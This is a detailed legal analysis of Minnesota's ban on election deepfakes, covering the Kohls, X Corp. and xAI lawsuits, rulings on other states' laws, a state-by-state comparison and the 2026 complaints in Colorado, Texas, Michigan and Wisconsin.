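The injunction provision is probably the part of section 609.771 most at risk. The voting law let officials and injured people ask a court to "prevent or restrain" a violation if there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to commit one. Stras called this a "prior restraint of the worst kind". The law required little evidence, the orders could last indefinitely, and a preliminary order would in effect be final because so little time remained before an election.

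Section 609.771 uses similar words to allow an injunction against someone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" it, and it has no special procedure for a quick final decision. The deepfake law limits private lawsuits to depicted individuals and injured candidates, while the voting law let any injured person sue. But that limit does little to protect speakers, since an opposing candidate has the most to gain from silencing an ad.

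In its August opinion, the court took no position on the voting law's other remedies. A court could likewise block injunctions under the deepfake law and leave its criminal penalties in place until a later ruling. Candidates would then lose the only part of the law they can use themselves. Jake Johnson, for example, could still have reported Brad Finstad's ad to a prosecutor but could not have asked a judge to stop it.

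### Kohls v. Ellison

The first lawsuit grew out of a fake campaign ad for Kamala Harris that Kohls, who posts online as Mr Reagan, published in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The video's title on YouTube included the word "PARODY". Elon Musk shared the video on his platform X without the label, and Franson reposted Musk's version. It eventually drew more than 100 million views.

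Some prominent people thought the image would fool viewers. Senator Amy Klobuchar complained that it broke X's rules on manipulated media. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brief, Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, was certain that most people would not take it for a joke. The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted such remarks because they needed to show that Minnesota might prosecute.

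Kohls and Franson sued Ellison and a county attorney on September 27, 2024, and asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later. Judge Laura Provinzino heard the motion in December and denied it on January 10, 2025.

#### The expert who cited an invented article

One of Ellison's two experts was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The plaintiffs' lawyers found that his declaration cited a journal article that did not exist. Ellison acknowledged that Hancock's use of ChatGPT had produced the false citations, and asked to file a corrected version. Provinzino refused and threw out the whole declaration on the day she denied the injunction, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page about the case by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the law firm that brought it. She wrote that the attorney general had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to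 check what he filed.

The episode embarrassed a state defending a law on AI fakes, but it doesn't affect whether the law is constitutional. Minnesota did lose evidence, because under strict scrutiny it has to prove that milder measures would fail, and Hancock was one of its two witnesses on that subject. The state could still find another expert before a trial.

#### Why Kohls could not sue

Kohls lost because he lacked standing. To have standing, a person who sues must have suffered, or credibly face, a harm the court can remedy. Provinzino decided that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute because he labeled them as parody, so he did not credibly face harm from it. The Eighth Circuit agreed on February 9, 2026, in an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton.

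Kohls also argued that the law would scare others away from sharing his work, which would cost him income. The judges found no evidence of that and noted that people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's excerpt of the opinion.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to reconsider in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the statute has no exception for labels and that the word "parody" appeared in the title on the web page, outside the video. Their main objection was to the court's test for standing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let people challenge a law if it "arguably" prohibits what they want to say. The Eighth Circuit had applied a test that is harder for a plaintiff to pass, deciding that Minnesota's law did not in fact prohibit Kohls's videos.

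This was a good objection. A speaker can face a real risk of prosecution even if a jury would eventually acquit, and well-known politicians had called this video deceptive. The court also used the word "arguably" when it considered Franson's repost in the same opinion. Schulman and colleagues listed six other federal appeals courts that follow the more generous test. The Eighth Circuit still refused to rehear the case and gave no reason.

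Although Kohls lost, a federal appeals court wrote that Minnesota's law does not cover his labeled videos. He could show that opinion to any prosecutor who considered charging him.

#### Why Franson waited too long

Franson had standing, because her repost had no label and a reasonable person could have believed that Harris said those things. But she lost her request for an emergency order because she sued sixteen months after the law passed, and a plaintiff seeking such an order has to act quickly. Franson had voted for the law, and her lawyers explained that she supported the protections against sexual deepfakes in the same bill.

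Franson argued that the delay should count only from the 2024 amendments. The court answered that those changes "altered only the timing and penalty provisions" and left the basic ban as it was. That description omits the switch to reckless disregard, but the switch made the law milder, so it gave Franson no new reason to sue, and her own lawyers had called it irrelevant to her. She also argued that there were no federal elections in 2023. The court replied that there were state and local elections that year, and that her complaint was not limited to federal candidates.

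Franson's lawyers argued that, under earlier Eighth Circuit decisions, delay matters only when the harm is over and can't be undone. Her alleged harm was continuing because the law was still in force. That argument has some appeal, particularly because courts normally regard even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. But trial judges have discretion over preliminary injunctions, and the appeals court considered only whether Provinzino had abused hers.

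#### What the ruling left open

Some news reports made the February decision sound more final than it was. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that the lower court had dismissed the lawsuit, but Provinzino had only refused to block the law while the suit continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) described the result more accurately.

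The appeals judges did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The plaintiffs' lawyer told them at oral argument that his clients wanted guidance on that question, and Colloton replied in the opinion that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give. He added that the case might have been close to a final decision by then if both sides had not agreed to pause it during the appeal.

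Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction, for which her delay would matter much less, and Kohls can submit more evidence of standing. The case went back to Provinzino after the refusal to rehear it, and she has kept it on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit by X Corp. That is the latest known step, so no court has ruled on Franson and Kohls's main claim more than two years after they sued.

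### X Corp. v. Ellison

X Corp., the company behind Musk's platform, sued Ellison in April 2025, claiming that section 609.771 violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicts with Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. According to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, Provinzino paused the constitutional claims in July until the Eighth Circuit decided the Kohls appeal, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead.

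X asked for a ruling on that claim in August and lost on December 2, again for lack of standing. Provinzino held that X had not shown the awareness or intent that the crime requires. Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* quotes her finding that X had not shown it ever received a report of a deepfake. She also found that X was "agnostic" about why its users posted. X's lawyer had admitted at the hearing that its filings did not show the required intent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

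The law makes it a crime to enter into an agreement to disseminate a deepfake, and X also suggested that its terms of service could be such an agreement. Provinzino rejected this because neither X nor its users accept those terms for the purpose of spreading deepfakes.

The decision did not address the First Amendment or determine whether Section 230 overrides Minnesota's law, but it showed how the law's narrow intent requirement helps the state. The requirement lets Minnesota argue that the law restricts little speech, and it makes the law hard to challenge because few companies will tell a judge that they plan to spread fakes to hurt a candidate.

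X then filed an amended complaint. Ellison asked the court to dismiss it in September 2026, arguing that the company still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. X could strengthen its case on knowledge by describing specific fakes that it left online after users reported them. Intent would still be difficult to show for a company that calls itself neutral.

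Franson's claim is more likely to lead to a decision, because the Eighth Circuit has already accepted her standing. A prosecution could also lead to one. Anyone charged over a picture like the one of Schwarze could raise the First Amendment as a defense without proving standing, and the Minnesota courts would have to rule on that defense.

### Rulings on other states' laws

Challengers have done better in California, which passed two deepfake laws in September 2024 after Governor Gavin Newsom saw the Harris video and promised to make such videos illegal. Kohls also sued there, along with the Babylon Bee and others, and Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025.

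#### California's ban on deceptive content

The first law, AB 2839, let people sue anyone who knowingly shared materially deceptive election content, starting 120 days before an election. It exempted satire only if the satirist labeled it. Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it a "hammer instead of a scalpel", and made the order permanent the following August. He agreed that deepfakes pose real risks to elections but wrote that the state could not deal with them by "censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

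Much of his reasoning would apply in Minnesota. He relied on *Alvarez* and found that California's law covered much speech that causes no recognized legal harm. He accepted that the state could punish some deepfakes as defamation or fraud, but thought the law's improper uses would regularly outnumber its proper ones. He also preferred counterspeech, as the Eighth Circuit does. Minnesota would have difficulty distinguishing its definition from California's, which also depended on what a reasonable person would take to be authentic.

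Other parts of the ruling apply less well to Minnesota's law. Mendez objected that California's AB 2839 both restricted satirists' speech and compelled it, by requiring parodies to carry a label that would "kill the joke". Minnesota doesn't require a label. AB 2839 also covered fakes of ballots and voting equipment, while section 609.771 covers only fakes of a person's speech or conduct. The California law was aimed at content likely to harm a candidate, but Minnesota's also covers fakes that help one. Mendez found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague, but the Eighth Circuit's August opinion makes that conclusion less likely in Minnesota.

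Minnesota's law is harder to defend than California's in one respect, because it allows jail time, while California's allowed only civil lawsuits. If California's law was too broad, Minnesota needs a very strong justification for attaching criminal penalties to a similar definition.

#### California's rule for platforms

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain deepfakes that users reported. California argued that these fakes were unprotected lies causing "specific tangible harms", according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez did not have to decide whether that was right, because he ruled that Section 230 overrides the law. He permanently barred California from enforcing it against X and the video platform Rumble. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (US District Court for the Eastern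 District of California, 2025) states that the court did not rule on the companies' other claims.

The ruling therefore adds nothing to the free speech case against Minnesota's law, but it helps explain why X won in California and has not won in Minnesota. AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms, so X plainly had something to lose. Minnesota's law applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake with the required intent, but it does not require platforms to remove anything.

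#### Montana and Hawaii

A Montana law prohibits campaigns from using AI in advertisements to misrepresent a candidate's position. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing that law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the decision was based on free speech concerns and allowed the committee to run ads it had planned for the general election.

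Watters thought the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement because people had filed complaints during the primary and the state's campaign regulator had acted on them. Minnesota has no known record of enforcing its deepfake law, which makes a similar finding harder to obtain and may help the law survive. The Montana decision is also an imperfect guide because a ban on misrepresenting a candidate's position can lead officials to judge political arguments, while section 609.771 requires them to judge whether a picture or recording looks real.

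The Babylon Bee won an injunction against Hawaii's deepfake law in January 2026. Schulman and colleagues noted that the judge there used the more generous test for standing that they wanted applied to Kohls.

None of these rulings binds a judge in Minnesota, but *281 Care Committee* and the August 2026 decision bind Provinzino, and they support the same conclusion as the ruling on AB 2839. The state's best argument is probably that realistic fakes of real people cause a kind of harm that those two cases did not involve. Even if a court accepts that argument, the state would still have to explain why the law does not require an intent to deceive.

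### The lawsuit over nude images

Another Minnesota case may clarify what state of mind the First Amendment requires. Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging the state's separate 2026 law against tools that make fake nude images of real people. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes the law as one of strict liability, meaning a company can be fined up to $500,000 per violation even if it didn't know about or intend the violation.

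A trial judge refused to block that law, partly because he thought xAI had waited too long. But the Eighth Circuit put it on hold on October 2, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A final ruling that companies must at least know what their tools are producing to be held liable would have little effect on section 609.771, which already requires knowledge or reckless disregard. A ruling that recklessness is not enough would matter more, because prosecutors could then convict only people who knew they were spreading a fake.

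## How would other states' laws treat the same message?

The text message about Adam Schwarze would probably not have violated the rules on AI in campaign material in Texas, Michigan, Colorado, Arizona or Wisconsin, even if the picture had looked exactly like a photograph. The Texas and Wisconsin rules do not cover still images. The Michigan, Colorado and Arizona rules do, but they apply only close to an election, and the message went out too early. Minnesota's law is unusual because it also applies in the weeks before a party convention.

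### Bans, labels and states with neither

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, and news reports still used that figure in October. At least 28 of them require a disclosure, Walker reported. Such laws allow AI-generated campaign material if it is labeled. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even if they are labeled, according to an article carried by the Kansas Press Association. The other 19 states have no law specifically on election deepfakes.

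Most of these laws are recent. California and Texas passed the first ones in 2019, and the count was 23 when Kuckuk (2025) briefed Vermont legislators for the NCSL in April 2025. The categories are not clear-cut. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, an overview with maps dated July 2026, also finds 31 states but classifies Oregon's law as a fourth ban.

A ban is not always stricter than a disclosure law. Maryland's ban, which took effect on June 1, 2026, carries up to five years in prison, compared with 90 days for most first offenses in Minnesota. But a Maryland prosecutor must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and the law does not define that harm. Misleading Republicans about Schwarze's ties to Haley might not count as harm. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* also lists Maryland among the few states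 where only the government can enforce such laws, so Schwarze could not have sued.

Disclosure laws vary just as much. In Louisiana, leaving a required warning off a campaign ad can lead to two years in prison if the ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters. But the state's June 2026 law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake picture of Schwarze would not need a warning there, although one of a candidate for governor would.

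Some states without a law have tried to pass one. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in August, in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, that Massachusetts House bills had stalled in the state Senate. Oklahoma legislators had not acted either. Ramos (2026), in *Will Oklahoma join more than 30 other states regulating AI in elections?*, found that the state's Ethics Commission was considering whether it needed its own rules.

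Candidates in these states have to rely on older law. In North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads, Democrat Jessica Bichler sent state Senator Michael Lee a cease-and-desist letter in August over his AI-generated ads. Candidates usually claim defamation, but that would fit the Schwarze picture poorly. A few states, such as Montana and Virginia, offer a more useful claim because they treat a person's face and voice somewhat like property. A candidate there can sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a copied trademark. Schwarze would not have to show that the picture damaged his reputation, because the claim concerns the use of his likeness.

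### The April message in five other states

Suppose someone had sent the same text in another state, attacking a U.S. Senate candidate, also at least 117 days before the primary and about six weeks before a party convention. The table compares the main rules, with Minnesota's for reference.

| State | Still image covered? | Realism required | Does a label cure it? | Period covered | Who can act | Penalty for a first offense |
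|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Yes | Reasonable person would believe it | No exception, but a clear label can defeat the realism test | 90 days before a convention; from the start of absentee voting before an election | Prosecutors; depicted individuals, injured candidates and government attorneys can seek an injunction | Usually up to 90 days in jail and $1,000 |
| Texas | No, video only | Appears to show a real person's action | No | 30 days before an election | Prosecutors; people harmed can seek an injunction | Up to a year in jail and $4,000 |
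| Michigan | Yes, if made with AI | Reasonable viewer would believe it | Yes | 90 days before an election | Prosecutors; depicted individuals and injured candidates can seek an injunction | Misdemeanor |
| Colorado | Yes, if made with AI | Falsely appears authentic or truthful | Yes | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Secretary of state, after a complaint; depicted candidates can sue | Civil penalty, plus damages in a lawsuit |
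| Arizona | Yes | Reasonable person would think it real | Yes | 90 days before an election | State officials; candidates can sue under a separate law | Civil penalty |
| Wisconsin | No, sound and video only | None | Yes | All year | State ethics commission | Up to $1,000 |

Texas has the longest jail term of the six but one of the narrowest laws. The text, reprinted by the National Law Review, covers only a "deep fake video" made with intent to deceive. The same person must both create the video and cause its publication, so the law might not apply to a campaign that passed along a stranger's fake. A bill in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have extended the crime to images, sound recordings and written text made with AI. But a Texas candidate who filed a complaint in September 2026 still relied on the 2019 video law.

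Michigan's law most resembles Minnesota's. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 168.932f* (2023) says deceptive media includes any image that shows a person engaging in speech or conduct that never happened, if a reasonable viewer would believe it. The law also covers federal elections. A Michigan jury would therefore face the same arguments about how real the picture looked and whether standing beside Haley is "conduct".

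The sender would have two more defenses in Michigan. Michigan's law covers only pictures produced by artificial intelligence, so it would not cover a composite made by hand in a photo editor. The sender must also intend to change how people vote by deceiving them, according to a summary by State and Federal Communications (2023). Someone who expected everybody to recognize the picture as a cartoon would not have that intent. Minnesota's law does not require an intent to deceive.

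Colorado's law also covers images and federal candidates. *House Bill 24-1147* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defines a deepfake as AI-generated content that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" and shows someone saying or doing something they did not. The published session law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) excludes minimal AI edits that do not change what a reasonable person would take from the picture. That exclusion would cover smoothing Schwarze's skin but not adding Haley to the picture.

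The sender could have complied in Colorado by labeling the picture. The label must say that somebody edited the picture and that what it shows only appears to be authentic. Its lettering must be at least as large as the largest other text in the picture. The file's metadata must include the same statement, the name of the AI tool, and the date and time of creation. The Colorado Attorney General (2024) advised that both the visible label and the metadata must be permanent or hard to remove "when feasible". That qualification would matter for a text message, because texting services often strip metadata.

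Arizona passed two deepfake laws in 2024, which WashU Law lists as Senate Bill 1359 and House Bill 2394. The first requires a label on a deceptive deepfake of a candidate in the 90 days before an election. The second lets a candidate ask a court to declare that an item is a digital impersonation. It may be the only law in the five states that could have helped Schwarze in April, because it is not limited to that 90-day period. The remedy for a politician is mostly the declaration, but a judge's finding that the picture was fake would have been useful to show delegates.

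Wisconsin's rule is the simplest to apply. Campaign ads must disclose AI-generated sound or video, however unrealistic it is, so nobody has to decide what a reasonable person would believe. But the rule does not cover still images. It is also part of the state's campaign finance law, which concerns state and local candidates, so it probably does not apply to a U.S. Senate race.

If the text went out three weeks before the primary instead, an unlabeled, photorealistic AI image of Schwarze and Haley shaking hands would probably violate the laws of Michigan, Colorado and Arizona, provided the sender had the required state of mind. The image would still be legal under the Texas and Wisconsin rules, though a video of the same handshake could be a crime in Texas.

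### What happened to complaints in 2026

#### Colorado

The clearest outcome came from Colorado, where a hearing officer dismissed a complaint by Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat from Fort Collins. In June the Independence Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, had posted a video in which an AI-generated Kipp, working as a grocery cashier, refuses to give a customer change and says the money should go to education. Kipp had co-sponsored the legislation behind Proposition NN, a ballot measure that let the state keep revenue it would otherwise have refunded to taxpayers.

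Kipp complained to the secretary of state's office on August 5, and Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law* described her complaint as the first under the 2024 law. The state's Elections Division took up the case in September and argued that the institute had left out the clear disclaimer the law requires. The video's only disclaimer was a joke about how rarely anyone gets a human cashier now, in much smaller lettering than the rest of the text.

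Hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed that the disclaimer was inadequate, partly because it stayed on screen for only about three seconds, but the institute won because the law exempts satire and parody. According to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), the Elections Division had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The law does not define satire or parody, so Cowles had to decide what the terms meant. Kipp cannot refile the complaint. Two other complaints under the same law were still awaiting review in late November.

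The decision does not bind judges because it came from an administrative hearing, although CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) called the dispute a court case. It still shows one advantage of Colorado's system, which is that Kipp did not have to persuade a prosecutor or pay for a lawsuit, because the state investigated and argued the case itself. But the dismissal was not reported until November 25, more than three months after her complaint and three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN.

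The sender of a cartoonish Schwarze picture could have used the same defense in Colorado, even without a label. A plain picture of two politicians side by side would be harder to defend as satire, because it is not clear what the joke would be.

Montana's regulator reached a similar result for still images. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* reports that Commissioner Christopher Gallus decided to dismiss three complaints about mailers from former legislator Dan Bartel's political committee. Gallus concluded that the AI-made images qualified for the state's satire or parody exemption. The institute represents Bartel, so this is the winning side's account of the decision.

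#### Texas

In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, accused the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, of a crime after his campaign posted two ads with AI-generated videos of her. One showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". She filed a complaint and a sworn affidavit with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on September 19, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026). The campaign removed the videos the next day.

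The two sides disagreed about what "within 30 days of an election" means. If the days are counted back from Election Day, November 3, the period began on October 4, about two weeks after the videos came down. Goodwin counted back from October 19, when in-person early voting began, which put the start on September 19, the day she filed, when the videos were still public.

The statute's wording favors Patrick, since it refers to an election and does not mention early voting. But Goodwin had a good practical point, because many Texans vote well before Election Day. Minnesota's legislature avoided this argument in 2024 when it tied the covered period to the start of absentee voting. If someone in Minnesota had posted the same videos on September 19, the state's law would have applied, because its covered period had resumed a day earlier.

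Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, also called the videos "an obvious parody" that no reasonable person could see any other way. A shirt with a pun gives that defense some support. Goodwin's campaign said taking the videos down looked like an admission of guilt, but a cautious lawyer might have advised removing them even if they were legal. It is unclear whether the sheriff's office or a prosecutor pursued the complaint further.

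#### Arizona

Walker counted Arizona among the places where candidates or officials faced legal complaints over deepfakes in 2026. The Arizona dispute arose in September in the East Valley, the suburbs east of Phoenix, and could have tested the state's law. It is not clear whether it led to a ruling.

#### Michigan

Michigan's law had its main test in the Republican primary for governor. A June ad from Aric Nesbitt, who later left the race, used AI to show him driving a tractor toward the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. At the end, an AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel told viewers that the video was made with AI and showed "speech and conduct that did not occur".

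Nesbitt's campaign turned the required label into another joke by having a fake of a second Democrat deliver it. The statement seems to combine the wording of two Michigan rules, the deepfake law and a rule requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political advertising. The disclaimer rule exempts satire and parody, according to the law firm Elias Law Group.

Another candidate, 78-year-old businessman Perry Johnson, published an AI-generated ad in which he dodges punches from his rival John James. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) reported that AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan by mid-July. Campaigns may have been complying, or the most striking ads may have been too absurd to deceive anyone. Representative Penelope Tsernoglou, who sponsored the law, still worried that the technology was moving too fast.

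#### Wisconsin

Wisconsin's disclosure law was little help to Rebecca Cooke when Representative Derrick Van Orden posted fake videos of her on X. Van Wagtendonk reported that the law does not require disclosures on social media content. Cooke's lawyers instead sent Van Orden a letter calling the videos defamatory, according to *Cooke calls Van Orden’s AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* (Epperson, 2026). Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

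### Is a label better than a ban?

Most disclosure laws and bans prohibit sending voters a convincing, unlabeled fake days before an election, if the law covers that format and candidate. They differ on whether a label makes the fake legal.

The best argument for requiring a label is that the sender can still make the point. Someone could still illustrate Schwarze's donation to Haley by showing the two together, as long as recipients learned that the scene was invented. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that disclosures let the public see such material while fully understanding that it "does not depict reality". It also considers the Texas and Minnesota bans legally doubtful since a judge ruled against California's law.

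Minnesota's law is harder to defend in court because a challenger can point to 28 states that chose labels, a less restrictive approach. Minnesota would need evidence that labels don't work, and the evidence is mixed. In experiments with 7,579 Americans, described in the Kansas Press Association article, people who saw warning labels on misleading AI images were less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified the images as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share them.

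Disclosure laws can also be challenged. Montana's allows labeled deepfakes, but a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, Lutey reported.

Supporters of a ban can answer that a label doesn't help a person who objects to the fake itself. Whitmer had no obvious remedy under Michigan's deepfake law against the tractor video because the ad was labeled as fake. A label can also disappear when someone crops or forwards a picture. A consultant who sends anonymous texts has little reason to add a label, so a disclosure law mostly burdens campaigns that are willing to identify themselves.

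The ban's weakness is that somebody has to decide how real the item looks, and a jail sentence may depend on the answer. Disclosure laws avoid this problem less often than their supporters suggest. Michigan, Colorado and Arizona require a label only if the item looks real enough, and the Kipp case depended on whether a video was satire. Wisconsin avoids the question by requiring a label on all AI-generated sound and video in covered ads. The drawback is that even an obvious cartoon needs a warning, and such warnings can make viewers distrust honest material.

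Minnesota's ban may also achieve less than its wording suggests. The Eighth Circuit decided that the law didn't cover Christopher Kohls's videos because he had labeled them as parody. If state courts agree, a clear label protects the sender in Minnesota much as it does in Michigan. The ban would then go further than a disclosure law only when a label is too small or vague to correct the false impression, and many disclosure laws already reject labels that viewers can't easily read. The state has to defend a criminal ban under strict scrutiny for that modest gain.

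Laws of either kind face a further objection if they are limited to AI. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, point out that a dishonest campaign can switch to a different tool if the law defines the technology narrowly, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing. They would punish narrow kinds of deception instead. Minnesota already follows part of this advice, because its law covers a fake made by any technical means.

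Michigan comes closer to their advice in another respect, because it requires intent to deceive voters. Minnesota could add that requirement and an explicit exception for clearly labeled material while keeping its broader definition and its convention period. The amended law would be easier to defend in court and would still cover a convincing, unlabeled picture sent to delegates in April to fool them.
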